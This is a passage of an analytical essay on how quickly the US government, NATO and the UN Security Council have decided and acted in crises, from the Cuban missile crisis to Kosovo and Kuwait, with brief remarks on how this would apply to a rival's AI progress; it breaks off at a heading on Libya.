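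On Wednesday Kennedy kept to his public schedule to avoid suspicion, and his advisers argued without him. According to the historian Mark White, Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, argued for a blockade, while Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, wanted military action. By Thursday Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, had taken up a point from George Ball of the State Department, that a surprise attack on a small country would be an American Pearl Harbor. Late that night the president dictated a record of the day, which appears in the National Archives' *Leaders in Crisis*. He said that opinion had "obviously switched" from a first strike to a blockade, and that the consensus was to begin it on Sunday night.

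The Joint Chiefs tried to change Kennedy's mind on Friday morning. *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali and Zelikow, 2001) shows General Curtis LeMay of the air force telling him that a blockade would lead right into war and was almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich. Kennedy expected that if he bombed Cuba, the Soviets would at some point take Berlin by force, leaving him no response except nuclear weapons. He left to give campaign speeches in Ohio and Illinois, and while he was away Bundy, Acheson and McCone argued for an air strike again.

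On Saturday afternoon Kennedy read plans for a blockade and an air strike, and said he was ready to go ahead with the blockade. He also wanted the air strike prepared, and on Sunday he questioned his generals about it again. Taylor said they could destroy at best 90% of the missiles they had located. Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962) estimates that these were probably no more than 60% of the missiles on the island. Even the strike Taylor hoped for would therefore probably have left nearly half of them.

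By McNamara's rule, the window for an air strike had already closed. On Tuesday the CIA had guessed that the missiles would be fully operational within two weeks. By Friday its analysts had judged two sites operational, and on Saturday the National Security Council heard that the Soviets could fire 16 missiles about 18 hours after deciding to. Saturday was also the first day on which the air force could have struck. The government was thus too slow for the action it had first preferred, and it escaped the consequences by choosing one that could still work when the missiles were ready. (The Joint Chiefs never accepted McNamara's rule, and still wanted to attack.)

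### Who had to agree

Kennedy could order the navy to sea on his own authority. A memorandum by McCone in the State Department's records lists the option of a blockade without a declaration of war, with the president relying on resolutions Congress had already passed. McNamara thought an invasion, by contrast, would require calling up more reserves than Congress had authorized, which would mean declaring a national emergency. Kennedy told congressional leaders about the blockade on Monday the 22nd, shortly before he announced it on television, and didn't ask them to vote.

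Kennedy also informed his allies without asking their permission. Rusk had wanted to delay the blockade until Monday to allow time to consult them. According to the State Department's *Minutes of the 506th Meeting of the National Security Council*, the consultation consisted of envoys and CIA experts using the photographs to brief the French, West German and British leaders. This added about a day.

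The administration did seek one outside vote, from the Organization of American States (OAS), which included most countries of the Americas. Rusk considered the Rio Treaty, the region's defence pact, the best legal basis for a blockade, according to the JFK Library's *Minutes of the 507th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962). On the first day he had warned that members might need two or three days to get instructions from their governments, and Vice President Lyndon Johnson had said he didn't rely on them for much. The OAS council approved the measure by 19 votes to none on 23 October, the day after the speech. Uruguay's delegate abstained because he had no instructions, then voted in favour a day later. Kennedy signed the order on the evening of the 23rd, and the blockade took effect at 10 a.m. on the 24th.

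This vote is weak evidence that international bodies can authorize action in a day. Kennedy had announced the blockade before the vote, and forty warships were already in position by Sunday, so nobody's plans had to wait for a reluctant member. The delegates were deciding whether to back a neighbour that had already committed itself, against missiles that could reach some of their own countries.

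| Dates in 1962 | Events | Part of total response time | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-July or early September to 16 October | Build-up, arrival of the missiles, photographs | Recognition | 6 weeks to 3 months |
| 16 to 20 October | From air strike to blockade | Deliberation | 4 days |
| 20 to 23 October | Allied briefings, speech, OAS vote | Authorization | 3 days |
| 23 to 28 October | Blockade, bargaining, Khrushchev's agreement | Execution | 5 days |

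The boundaries are debatable. If only the president's approval was required, authorization took no time, and the three days count as execution. The end date is also too early, because a blockade couldn't remove missiles already in Cuba, and work on the sites continued. On Saturday 27 October a missile brought down a U-2 and killed its pilot. Almost all the advisers at first wanted to attack the anti-aircraft sites the next morning, but the president refused.

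That evening Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States needed a Soviet commitment by the next day to remove the missiles from Cuba. In return, the United States would promise not to invade the island. He added that American missiles in Turkey would be gone soon after the crisis, although NATO would formally have to decide that. White describes this as a secret part of the settlement. The allies could hardly have agreed on the Turkish missiles overnight, so the president avoided a delay by not asking them. Khrushchev accepted on Sunday morning. Soviet ships were still carrying missiles away on 9 November.

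### What made it quick

In a December 1962 interview (The American Presidency Project, *Television and Radio Interview*, 1962), Kennedy retold a story about Abraham Lincoln, who voted no after his whole cabinet voted aye and announced that the noes had it. Kennedy's own advisers were still divided on 20 October, during the Cuban missile crisis, but he didn't have to wait for them to agree. He contrasted this with the written answer he owed Khrushchev after their 1961 meeting in Vienna, which took many weeks because the State Department had to coordinate it with the British, French and West Germans.

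Kennedy consulted only about 15 people, later known as the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, or ExComm. On the first day he wanted hardly anyone else at the State Department to know, and Bundy proposed describing the meetings as budget reviews. Secrecy gave the group time to change their minds without having to defend each position in public. That time was limited, because McNamara expected the news to leak in about a week. By Saturday the press was close to uncovering the story.

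The military did much of the preparation before the crisis or during the debate. The armed forces had long been planning for Cuba, and the air force had target folders for every site it knew of except the missiles. While the advisers argued, military planners prepared for all the options at once, so Kennedy could choose late and still act quickly. The photographs helped again at this stage, because he could show them to allies who might otherwise have doubted him.

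Kennedy had also settled in advance whether to act at all. On 4 and 13 September he had publicly warned the Soviets against placing offensive weapons in Cuba. McNamara thought the missiles made no difference to the strategic balance, and Kennedy said ruefully that he should have said the month before that he didn't care. Because he had said the opposite, he thought doing nothing would increase the danger. Without such a commitment, a government might have spent its first week debating whether to act, which Kennedy's government barely discussed.

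### Would a one-day decision have been riskier?

Robert Kennedy claimed that a decision within 24 hours would have been different and would have carried far greater risks.

The transcripts strongly support the first part. At the end of the first meeting, the president expected to bomb the missiles. By the evening he was less definite and said only that he wanted to be ready, but the discussion was still mostly about how much to bomb. He later agreed with his brother, saying in the December interview that if they had had to act in the first 24 hours, they probably wouldn't have chosen as prudently.

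Kennedy also said that when he showed the evidence to congressional leaders on the 22nd, several preferred a different course, including Senators Richard Russell and William Fulbright, who wanted an invasion. Kennedy thought they would probably have come round to the blockade if they had spent five days on the problem, as he had. First reactions don't always favour force, though. In a message that same day, the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, made what Kennedy considered the best argument for taking no action.

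Historians have good reason to distrust Robert Kennedy's *Thirteen Days*. He presents himself as a steady advocate of the blockade, but White shows that on the first day he favoured an invasion and wondered aloud whether they could stage an incident to justify one. McNamara introduced the blockade, Thompson often argued for it better, and Ball first made the comparison with Pearl Harbor. Sheldon Stern, in an essay for the History News Network, calls Kennedy a leading hawk throughout. On 19 October, Kennedy seems to have believed both that a sneak attack was not in American traditions, as White quotes him, and that facing the Soviet threat now would be better for their grandchildren, as Stern quotes him.

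These criticisms weaken Robert Kennedy's account of himself, but they hardly affect his claim about time and may even support it. On White's reading, he wanted an invasion on Tuesday and was arguing for the blockade by Friday, so he is an example of the change he describes. On Stern's reading, he changed much less, but the president, whose view counted, still changed his mind.

Another possibility is that the president decided early and spent the remaining days persuading the others. His recording from Thursday night, about 63 hours after Bundy's news, fits this. By then he had a blockade plan with a starting date, and he went off to campaign while his advisers kept arguing. In that case the real deliberation took less than three days, and some of the time listed in the table as deliberation was spent seeking consent. But he can't have settled on the blockade on the first day, when he was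 leaning towards an air strike. Most of the change in his thinking seems to have come over the next two days, though on Sunday he still ordered the air force to be ready to attack on Monday morning.

It is harder to establish whether an early strike would have been riskier. McNamara expected an air strike to kill several thousand Russians and provoke a major Soviet response. The Hoover essay argues that a strike could well have triggered nuclear war, and notes that there were 41,900 Soviet troops in Cuba, about ten times as many as US intelligence believed. But the extra days of debate didn't uncover that error, and Americans learned the true number 25 years later.

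The blockade was dangerous too. According to the same essay, US warships were dropping depth charges around a Soviet submarine on 27 October when its captain ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. Another officer talked him out of it. The delay also let the Soviets get their missiles ready, as LeMay had feared. Robert Kennedy is probably right that bombing would have been worse, but there is no way to test that.

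Kennedy had to make one decision in the crisis within hours, and he made it cautiously. After the loss of the U-2, his brother and his speechwriter Theodore Sorensen drafted the offer to Khrushchev in 45 minutes, and Kennedy sent it that evening instead of bombing. By then he had been thinking about Cuba for eleven days. People who have already worked through a problem can apparently decide quickly without being rash, but this doesn't show that they could do so on the first day.

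More time does not guarantee a good decision. The CIA spent more than a year preparing the Bay of Pigs landing, the failed attempt to overthrow Cuba's leader, Fidel Castro, in April 1961. President Kennedy recalled that his advisers had all agreed and had been wrong. His brother concluded that a president needs open disagreement as well as time.

### Korea and Afghanistan

President Harry Truman took even less time to decide to fight in Korea. North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950, when it was still Saturday the 24th in Washington, and Truman heard the news that evening at his home in Missouri. On Sunday the UN Security Council called on North Korea to withdraw, and Truman flew back to Washington to meet his advisers. On Monday evening, two days after the invasion, he ordered American air and naval forces to support the South. On Tuesday the Security Council recommended that UN members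 help the South. The Soviet Union could have vetoed this but was boycotting the Council. On Friday the 30th Truman committed ground troops, and the first of them went into battle on 5 July.

Truman told congressional leaders what he was doing but never asked Congress to authorize the war. The Security Council's recommendation, like the vote of the OAS twelve years later, came after the president had given his order. He also had forces nearby, in occupied Japan. But he was not carrying out an established policy. In January his secretary of state, Dean Acheson, had described an American defence line in the Pacific that left Korea out. The open invasion led Truman to reverse that position in two days. Because the decision was so fast, the first American unit to fight was small and badly equipped, and North Korean tanks drove through it.

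In 2001 Congress did vote, and did so quickly. Al-Qaeda attacked New York and Washington on 11 September. On the 14th the Senate voted 98 to 0, and the House of Representatives 420 to 1, to let the president use force against those he determined to be responsible and anyone who had harboured them. President George W. Bush signed the resolution on the 18th. He approved military plans at meetings on 21 September and 2 October, and the first strikes on Afghanistan came on 7 October, 26 days after the attacks. (NATO had invoked its mutual-defence clause on 12 September.)

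Congress authorized force before the president had settled on a military plan, partly reversing the usual order, and the resolution did not name a country. Authorization was complete after a week. The United States spent the next 19 days planning, moving forces and obtaining the use of bases and airspace from Afghanistan's neighbours, so faster approval in Washington would have saved little time. The Taliban government lost Kabul on 13 November, nine weeks after the attacks.

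### Threats that are harder to see

All three cases are famous partly because a president acted quickly, so they show roughly how fast a government can act rather than how long governments usually take. Once an American president accepts that an emergency is real, he can start military action within a few days if the forces are nearby, and within about four weeks if they aren't.

The Korean War, the Cuban missile crisis and September 11 can't show how long a government takes to agree on the facts when the evidence is in dispute. North Korean troops had crossed a border, and al-Qaeda had killed nearly 3,000 people. Kennedy's advisers agreed that the missiles were in Cuba, though they disagreed about almost everything else. Benchmark scores and AI companies' internal data are more like the refugee reports of September 1962 than the photographs of October. The House voted 420 to 1 to authorize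 force three days after the September 11 attacks, and it is hard to imagine Congress acting that quickly and with so little dissent based on a capability index.

The same governments were much slower when the danger was less obvious. The Hoover essay counts 23 signs in the two years before September 2001 that al-Qaeda was planning a major attack on the United States. Seven weeks before the attack, three FBI field offices each found an important clue, but none connected its clue to the others'. More clues might not have helped, since the agencies had no reliable way to combine the ones they had.

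Truman's government acted quickly in June 1950 but was slow to believe that China would enter the war. On 3 October the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, warned through the Indian ambassador that China would intervene if American troops crossed into North Korea. Officials in Washington thought he was bluffing. Chinese troops crossed the border in the second half of October and attacked within days, then broke off, which seemed to confirm that China's aims were limited. On 24 November the American commander, Douglas MacArthur, began an offensive that he hoped would end the war by Christmas. On 28 November, eight weeks after Zhou's warning, MacArthur reported that a massive Chinese attack had left him facing an entirely new war.

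## Why do ordinary security decisions take months?

Truman, Kennedy and Bush each faced an emergency that displaced all their other work. Most security questions start several levels below the president, with officials whose departments have different goals and who try to agree on advice before the question reaches him. They do this through a set of committees called the *interagency process*. A question that passes through all the committees can take months even when nobody is trying to delay it.

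### From working group to president

Congress created the National Security Council (NSC) in 1947 because it thought presidents were deciding with too little information from too few people. The council itself consists of the president and a few senior officials, but people also use the name for the White House staff who serve it. Most of the staff are specialists on loan from other departments for a year or two. Curlee (2026), in *The Purge*, describes four levels of committee, which have been in place since 1989. (She worked on the staff until the White House dismissed her in April 2025.)

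Suppose the State Department wants to cut off a hostile country's supply of some technology. A National Security Council staff member circulates a paper, and a committee of assistant secretaries and specialists turns it into a set of options. The options go to the Deputies Committee, the second-in-command of each department, which can send them back for more work or pass them up. The cabinet secretaries then meet without the president as the Principals Committee and settle on a recommendation. The national security adviser takes this to the president, who either decides on paper or calls a meeting of the full council.

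Kelly Adams-Smith, who managed the NSC's paperwork and meeting schedule from 2011 to 2013, explains that officials should settle each question at the lowest level they can and send up only what they can't resolve. This saves the president's time, but the most disputed questions have to pass through the most levels.

### Where the time goes

Before a committee meets, each department has to *clear* the paper, which means approving its wording. A department's regional experts, lawyers and budget office may all have to clear it first. The lawyers also check whether the president has the authority for each option, and if they object, the paper can go back to its drafters.

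The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, studied the process in 2015. *Reforming the National Security Council*, a summary three of the researchers wrote for War on the Rocks, reports that many NSC staff spent most of their day switching between e-mail systems to follow incoming reports and clear documents. Cabinet secretaries and their deputies complained that they had to sit through a normal working day's worth of meetings before they could start their own jobs. Lower committees were sending too many decisions up, so even the president sometimes debated tactics.

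Much of the delay comes from the search for consensus. In *The National Security Council's Decision-Making Process*, Jim Thompson of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), who served on the council's staff under Presidents Obama and Biden, argues that every department in effect has a veto. Proposals that threaten the Defense Department's budget or upset the State Department's diplomacy tend to be dropped before they reach the president, who instead sees small variations on existing policy. *National Security Reform* (Lamb 2016) traces this to the committees' lack of authority. They can suggest what departments should do but can't order it, so they either reach a stalemate or agree on something vague out of fatigue.

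These delays multiply. In a hypothetical example, a paper has to pass three committees. Each round at a committee takes two weeks, one to clear the paper and one to find a time to meet, and any of eight departments can demand another round. If each department does so with a probability of 10%, independently of the others, the chance that nobody objects is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. The paper then needs an average of 1/0.43, or 2.3, rounds at each committee, which comes to about 14 weeks for all three. Yet each department accepts the paper nine times out of ten. (Real departments probably object less often once a paper has met their concerns.)

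The largest study of the process, from 2008, drew on more than 300 experts. Its summary, reprinted in American Diplomacy's *Report of the Project on National Security Reform*, calls the White House a bottleneck because departments can't settle their differences and send everything to a small staff that is too busy to plan ahead. Like most of the other studies, it relies on cases and insiders' judgement rather than measured durations. CNAS relied largely on people who had worked in the system, and Thompson on his own experience.

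The studies may also exaggerate the problem. The Congressional Research Service's *Organizing the U.S. Government for National Security* observed in 2008 that critics often described the problem in terms of the solution they wanted, and that nobody had yet defended the existing system. Even the Project on National Security Reform conceded that the system had not failed in most cases, or in the most important ones. The system performed worst when several departments had to act at once, as they probably would against a foreign AI project.

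### The Afghanistan review of 2009

President Obama's decision to send more troops to Afghanistan is one of the few that outsiders can time closely. He had already approved about 21,000 extra troops and announced a new strategy in March 2009. On 30 August his new commander there, General Stanley McChrystal, sent Washington an assessment warning that the United States and its allies might no longer be able to win unless they reversed the Taliban's momentum within twelve months. In late September McChrystal asked for more troops, and his preferred option was 40,000.

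Obama first met his advisers about the assessment on 13 September, and they held about ten meetings over the next eleven weeks. They disagreed about what the war was for. McChrystal wanted enough soldiers to protect Afghan towns from the insurgents, while Vice President Joe Biden wanted a smaller force that would concentrate on al-Qaeda. In early November the US ambassador in Kabul, Karl Eikenberry, sent cables opposing the increase because he considered the Afghan president, Hamid Karzai, an inadequate partner.

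Some of the delay came from waiting for evidence. Afghanistan's presidential election in August had involved widespread fraud, and nobody knew until early November whether Karzai would stay in office. But most of the facts in McChrystal's assessment hardly changed during the autumn. The advisers were arguing about how much Afghanistan was worth to the United States, a question that more intelligence could not have settled.

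Obama gave the order on 29 November and announced on 1 December that he would send 30,000 troops and begin withdrawing them in July 2011. The Pentagon didn't need a new vote in Congress, because the 2001 authorization already covered the war. The decision took 91 days from the date of the assessment, a quarter of McChrystal's twelve months.

Former Vice President Dick Cheney accused Obama of dithering. Obama answered that none of the options had called for sending troops before 2010, so the review had not delayed anything. During the review, on 11 November, he had held up a chart that showed the reinforcements arriving over 18 months and told his advisers to move the curve to the left, so that the troops would arrive sooner. Nearly all of the 30,000 were in Afghanistan by the end of August 2010. On the original schedule, the last of them would have arrived in 2011 even if Obama had approved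 it in September. By this measure, the long review shortened the total response time, although he could presumably have asked for a faster schedule without eleven weeks of meetings.

### The search for bin Laden, 2010–2011

The CIA spent years looking for a courier who might lead it to Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda. In August 2010 it traced him to a large walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. CIA director Leon Panetta told President Obama about the compound in September. For the next several months CIA officers watched it and saw a tall man who walked in the garden and never left the compound, but they didn't get a clear picture of his face.

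By the middle of February 2011 officials thought the evidence was good enough to plan on, and Vice Admiral William McRaven, who commanded the military's special operations units, was preparing options. Obama chaired five NSC meetings, on 14 and 29 March and on 12, 19 and 28 April. Adams-Smith cites this decision as an example of the rare ones that need a series of meetings with the president. Obama could bomb bin Laden's compound, attack it with a drone, send in commandos by helicopter or ask Pakistan to join in. He turned against heavy bombing because it would kill bystanders and might leave no proof that bin Laden was dead.

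McRaven's men used April to rehearse. They wanted a night with little moonlight, so they had to go in the first days of May or wait about another month. At the last meeting, Biden advised against the raid and Defense Secretary Robert Gates preferred an attack from the air, but most of the others supported the raid. Obama said he would sleep on it and gave the order at 8:20 the next morning, 29 April. Cloud delayed the raid by a day, and the helicopters took off on 1 May, Washington time.

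| Part of total response time | Afghanistan strategy, 2009 | Bin Laden raid |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 2 weeks, from the assessment to the first meeting | 7 months, from the discovery of the compound to the first meeting |
| Deliberation | 11 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Authorization | Same day | One night |
| Execution | 9 months | 2 days, after rehearsals in April |

In both cases authorization took almost no time, because only the president had to give it. Obama's advisers disagreed in April 2011, as they had in 2009, but he didn't wait for them to agree. He had spent most of the eight months waiting for evidence. A clear photograph of bin Laden's face would have ended that wait at once, but faster committees couldn't have produced one. No comparable piece of evidence could have settled the 2009 argument between Biden and McChrystal.

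The evidence that bin Laden was in the compound never became conclusive, either. In April 2011 analysts' estimates still ranged from about 40% to 95%, and Obama treated the odds as even. He acted because waiting no longer helped much and had become risky. More people knew the secret each month, and the man in the garden might move. A government watching a rival's AI laboratory could easily face a similar choice, since it may never get proof of what the rival's best system can do.

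### Which approvals can come afterwards?

The law lets a president begin many military actions before Congress has approved them. In *Reasserting Congressional War Powers*, Ruhl (2026) argues that the framers of the Constitution gave Congress the sole power to declare war and left the president to repel sudden attacks, suppress rebellion and lead the forces in wars that Congress had authorized. Presidents have since claimed much more power. Their lawyers generally hold that a president can order an attack without Congress's approval if it serves an important national interest and is too limited to count as a war.

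After Vietnam, Congress tried to regain control over the use of force by passing the War Powers Resolution over President Nixon's veto on 7 November 1973 (Congressional Research Service, *Understanding the War Powers Resolution*). The Resolution declares that the president may send forces into hostilities only after a declaration of war, a specific law or an attack on the United States or its forces. It doesn't give the president any power to use force, and he relies on the Constitution for that (ABC News, 2026). If he acts alone, the Resolution requires him to report to Congress within 48 hours and stop within 60 days unless Congress approves, with up to 30 more days to withdraw troops safely.

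The 2026 war with Iran shows how weakly these deadlines constrain a president. The United States attacked on 28 February and President Trump notified Congress on 2 March, so the 60 days ended on 1 May. That day he told Congress that the hostilities had ended with a ceasefire on 7 April. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* disputes that a ceasefire stopped the 60-day count. In June both chambers passed a resolution directing him to halt hostilities, the first of its kind to pass both, according to The Standard's *Congress backed an Iran war powers resolution. Now what?* Its sponsor told Defense One (2026) that it was binding, but a 1983 Supreme Court ruling makes that doubtful because the resolution never went to the president to sign or veto. Fighting resumed on 7 July, and Trump's new notice started another 60-day period, according to The Straits Times'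 *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed* (2026).

FCNL (2026), a Quaker lobbying group, calls this restarting of the count a "renewed clock". It lists other ways around the limit, such as the Obama administration's argument that its 2011 air strikes in Libya were too limited to be "hostilities". In practice, a president who believes he has the authority can start an attack without waiting for Congress, and can often continue it for longer than 60 days.

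Covert action, in which the United States tries to influence events abroad without its role becoming public, works differently. The president must first sign a *finding*, a written statement that the action supports an identifiable foreign policy goal and is important to national security. In an emergency he can approve the action orally, but he must put the finding in writing within 48 hours. He normally has to inform the intelligence committees of Congress before the action begins, but in extraordinary circumstances he can inform only eight senior members of Congress. If he gives no notice beforehand, he must inform Congress "in a timely fashion" and explain why he waited. The members can object, but they don't vote on the operation.

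Congress tightened these rules in 1991 because of the Iran–Contra affair, in which President Reagan's staff secretly sold weapons to Iran and used some of the money to fund rebels in Nicaragua. In December 1985, Reagan signed a finding to approve a shipment sent the month before. The rules now prohibit such retroactive approval. In January 1986, he signed another finding that told the CIA not to inform Congress, which learned of the sales ten months later.

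| Legal route | Required before the action | Required afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Force on the president's own authority | The president's order | Report within 48 hours, approval by Congress within 60 days |
| Force authorized by Congress | A law passed by both chambers | Report within 48 hours |
| Covert action | The president's finding and, normally, notice to Congress | If there was no notice, an explanation to Congress |

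The raid on bin Laden was legally a covert action under Panetta's authority, and the CIA had told a few congressional leaders about the compound. Government lawyers wrote their opinions in secret while the military rehearsed, so legal review added little or no time overall. An attempt to sabotage a rival's AI programme might also be a covert action, though military cyber operations have their own approval rules.

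### The smaller council since 2025

President Trump has relied much less on the committees in his second term. On 22 January 2025, according to Curlee, the White House told 160 specialists on loan to the NSC to clear their desks. In May, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported a plan to halve a staff of about 350 and move many of its powers to the State and Defense departments. By June, Curlee writes, fewer than 50 policy experts were left. A source in NPR's *Trump shrinks National Security Council in major foreign policy shakeup* expected a cut only to the size at the end of Trump's first term, when Curlee counts about 119. (Administrations differ on whether to include support staff, so such totals are hard to compare.)

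Trump also replaced his national security adviser, Mike Waltz, with Marco Rubio, who remained secretary of state. Rubio's appointment became permanent in September 2026 (Martinez 2026, *Marco Rubio Appointed as Trump's Permanent National Security Advisor*). *White House to replace National Security Council's Europe chief amid broader shake-up* (Slattery, Pamuk and Landay 2026) reported that most National Security Council staff had played no part in key decisions since Rubio took over, though new appointments might restore some of the council's influence.

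Supporters say the new arrangement removes needless delay. An official quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration places dozens of National Security Council officials on leave* calls it a "complete reverse workflow", in which the president says what he wants and the departments do it. Others in the administration argued that cabinet members who get along don't need committees to resolve their disagreements.

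No available measurement compares decision speed before and after the cuts, but the cuts caused some delays of their own. Curlee reports that new appointees waited days or weeks for access to vital intelligence because the people who could have arranged it had gone. When senior staff tried to restart working-level meetings, the White House suspended the meetings, and nobody could hold one without the personal approval of Stephen Miller, the homeland security adviser.

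US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Curlee says the decision bypassed the usual process, and even most Pentagon leaders learned the exact timing only hours beforehand. But the CIA and special operations forces had been planning the operation for months, so skipping the committees did not make it quick. Skipping them also left the government without a clear plan for Venezuela afterwards.

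In the Iran war, the State Department didn't urge Americans to leave the region until two days after the first strikes, when much of the airspace had closed. Iran also shut the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil exports. Curlee blames the missing committees for both failures. She has reason to be bitter about the cuts, but her argument about the evacuation is convincing, since lower-level officials arrange flights and warnings while their superiors debate. Her argument about the strait is weaker, because Trump attacked even after the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned him that Iran might close it, and he might have ignored a committee too.

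### When presidents go around the committees

Presidents can avoid most of the bureaucracy that slows decisions. Kennedy did so in October 1962 by choosing about 15 advisers and meeting them in secret. Presidents or their national security advisers also directly ran the talks to end the Vietnam War, the opening to China and the 2007 troop increase in Iraq, according to the Center for American Progress' *Process Makes Perfect*, which draws on interviews with former national security advisers and cabinet members. The paper concludes that a president will get around any formal process that doesn't suit him.

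Lamb quotes the diplomat Richard Holbrooke, who thought that a president could personally see an important policy through if it involved few enough people and agencies, but could do this for only a very small number of issues. The decisions that presidents take out of the normal system tend to be secret and personally important to them. According to the Project on National Security Reform, such "end runs" sometimes work for a while and sometimes end like Iran–Contra.

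Leaving departments out of a decision can also slow down carrying it out. Madeleine Albright, a former secretary of state, told the interviewers that departments with no part in a decision either do nothing or do something the president doesn't want. A president could probably order a secret attack on a few foreign data centres with the help of a small group. But cutting off a rival's supply of chips would take thousands of officials in several departments, who would need to know the policy and how to enforce it.

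The president also has to know there is a decision to make. Panetta could take the news from Abbottabad straight to Obama because everyone in the government understood why bin Laden mattered. An analyst who noticed a worrying jump in a rival's AI might first have to convince colleagues, then other agencies, then the deputies. The president can't bypass the committees to deal with a danger until someone tells him about it.

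## How long do alliances and the UN Security Council take?

A president can bypass his own committees, but he must deal with any ally whose airfields he needs and any international body whose backing he wants. In the crises over Kuwait, Kosovo and Libya, and after the September 11 attacks, NATO and the UN Security Council made their first declarations within about a week, sometimes on the same day. They usually took one to several months to authorize force.

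### How NATO agrees

NATO, an alliance of 32 European and North American countries, never votes. NATO says its members consult until they reach a decision acceptable to all, and every committee follows the same rule. FOI's *NATO decision-making* (2024), a memo from the Swedish defence research agency, notes that the founding treaty doesn't mention this rule. In practice, consensus means nobody objects. The Congressional Research Service (2003) gives the example of Greece, which was immensely uncomfortable with going to war over Kosovo in 1999. Greece never had to vote for the war, and it chose not to object because it knew its allies wanted to act.

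The *silence procedure* makes it easier for members to give way. NATO's secretary general circulates a draft decision with a deadline, and the decision takes effect unless a member objects before then. *To Protect the Pledge*, an article in Columbia University's Journal of International Affairs, argues that this helps governments save face, because they can object anonymously or acquiesce without casting an official vote. But a single objection sends the draft back for more talks, and the secretary general can't overrule it.

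When an alliance needs every member's agreement, one determined member can hold up the rest for a long time. Sweden applied to join NATO in May 2022, and every member had to ratify its entry. It joined in March 2024, after waiting mainly for Turkey and Hungary.

### How the Security Council votes

The Security Council has 15 members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent, and the other ten serve two-year terms. A decision needs nine votes in favour, according to the United Nations' *Voting System*. Any permanent member can veto a decision by voting against it, unless the decision is procedural. An abstention does not count as a veto, and in 2020 a resolution passed with only one permanent member voting for it, according to *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*, from The Procedure of the UN Security Council.

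Putting a subject on the agenda is a procedural matter, so nine members can do it even if a permanent member objects. Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods* notes that governments disagreed in the UN's early years about which other questions were procedural.

The UN Charter requires a country that is party to a dispute to abstain only when the Council is voting on a peaceful settlement. A permanent member can therefore veto sanctions or the use of force against itself.

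Article 51 of the UN Charter lets a country that suffers an armed attack defend itself, with help from others, without waiting for the Security Council. The country can report to the Council afterwards. A rival's progress in AI is not an armed attack, so a government that struck first without the Council's permission would have a much weaker legal case.

### Article 5 in September 2001

Article 5 of NATO's treaty treats an armed attack on one member as an attack on all. In a phone call early on 12 September 2001, the day after al-Qaeda's attacks, Secretary General George Robertson suggested to the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, that NATO invoke it. Robertson then defended the idea in a five-and-a-half-hour meeting and made many calls to allied capitals (NATO 2016). That evening NATO invoked Article 5 for the first time.

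Under the declaration, Article 5 would apply if the allies determined that the attack had come from abroad (NATO, 2001). On 2 October a US official, Frank Taylor, briefed them on the investigation, and Robertson announced that the condition had been met (NATO, 2001). Two days later the allies agreed to eight measures the United States had requested. They were ready to send ships to the eastern Mediterranean and early-warning aircraft to support operations against terrorism, according to NATO's *Statement to the Press* (2001). The aircraft began patrolling over the United States on 9 October.

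By then the United States had been bombing Afghanistan for two days. It was acting in self-defence under its own command, so NATO's three-week wait for proof had not delayed the attack. The encyclopedia article *2001 NATO Article 5 contingency* reports that General Tommy Franks, who led the campaign, said he had no time to become an expert on the Danish air force.

The allies could also agree quickly because Article 5 lets each of them decide what help to give, so their agreement on 12 September did not commit any of them to fight.

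### Kosovo, 1998–1999

Kosovo was a province of Yugoslavia, and no NATO member was under attack there. Fighting between Serbian forces and Kosovar Albanians broke out at the end of February 1998. According to a history published by NATO, allied defence ministers asked on 12 June for an assessment of what the alliance might do.

On 23 September the Security Council demanded a ceasefire by 14 votes to none, with China abstaining (United Nations, *Security Council Demands All Parties End Hostilities and Maintain a Ceasefire*, 1998). The resolution did not authorize force. The next day NATO issued an activation warning, which tells members what forces a plan would require of them. Its secretary general, Javier Solana, emphasized that using force would take another decision, according to RFE/RL (1998).

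The allies made that decision on 13 October, four months after the ministers' request. Several had doubted that they could lawfully attack without a UN mandate, which Russia was sure to veto. Some also needed approval at home. The German parliament voted to take part on 16 October.

NATO's order delayed any strike by at least 96 hours. Solana said he hoped this would give negotiations time to work (NATO, 1998). The Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milošević, agreed to withdraw forces from Kosovo, and NATO called off the strikes.

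The agreement broke down within months. On 15 January 1999, Serbian forces killed about 40 civilians in the village of Račak. Two days later, a Sunday, Solana condemned the massacre on the allies' behalf (Solana, 1999, *Statement*). On 30 January, the allies agreed that Solana could authorize air strikes (NATO, 1999). They decided quickly partly because they had already settled their main argument in October.

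Solana didn't use this power for more than seven weeks, while diplomats held two rounds of peace talks in France. NATO (1999) reports that even after the talks failed, he consulted every ally again before giving the order on 23 March. The first strikes came the following evening. The delay from 30 January onwards was mostly a choice, because the allies were using the threat of bombing to get an agreement and would have lost that chance by bombing at once.

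### Kuwait, 1990–1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and the Security Council demanded its withdrawal the same day. Four days later the Council banned most trade with Iraq, and on 25 August it let navies stop ships to enforce the ban. On 29 November, 119 days after the invasion, it authorized countries helping Kuwait to use "all necessary means". The vote was 12 to two, with Cuba and Yemen against and China abstaining. The resolution gave Iraq until 15 January 1991 to leave, and the air attack began on 17 January.

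Moving the army took longer than getting the votes. American troops started arriving in Saudi Arabia within about a week of the invasion, but only enough to defend the country. On 8 November President George H. W. Bush announced that he would send enough reinforcements to attack, and they were still arriving in January. If the Council had approved an offensive in August, no force would have been ready to carry it out.

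The diplomacy took about a month. The US secretary of state, James Baker, spent much of November meeting the other Council members' foreign ministers one after another. His deadline was the end of the month, because the United States held the Council's rotating presidency in November and Yemen, which opposed the war, would hold it in December.

The British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, had argued that Kuwait's right to self-defence already made an attack lawful. Bush wanted the Security Council vote anyway, and it helped him at home. Congress authorized the war on 12 January, but the Senate vote was only 52 to 47.

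### Libya, 2011

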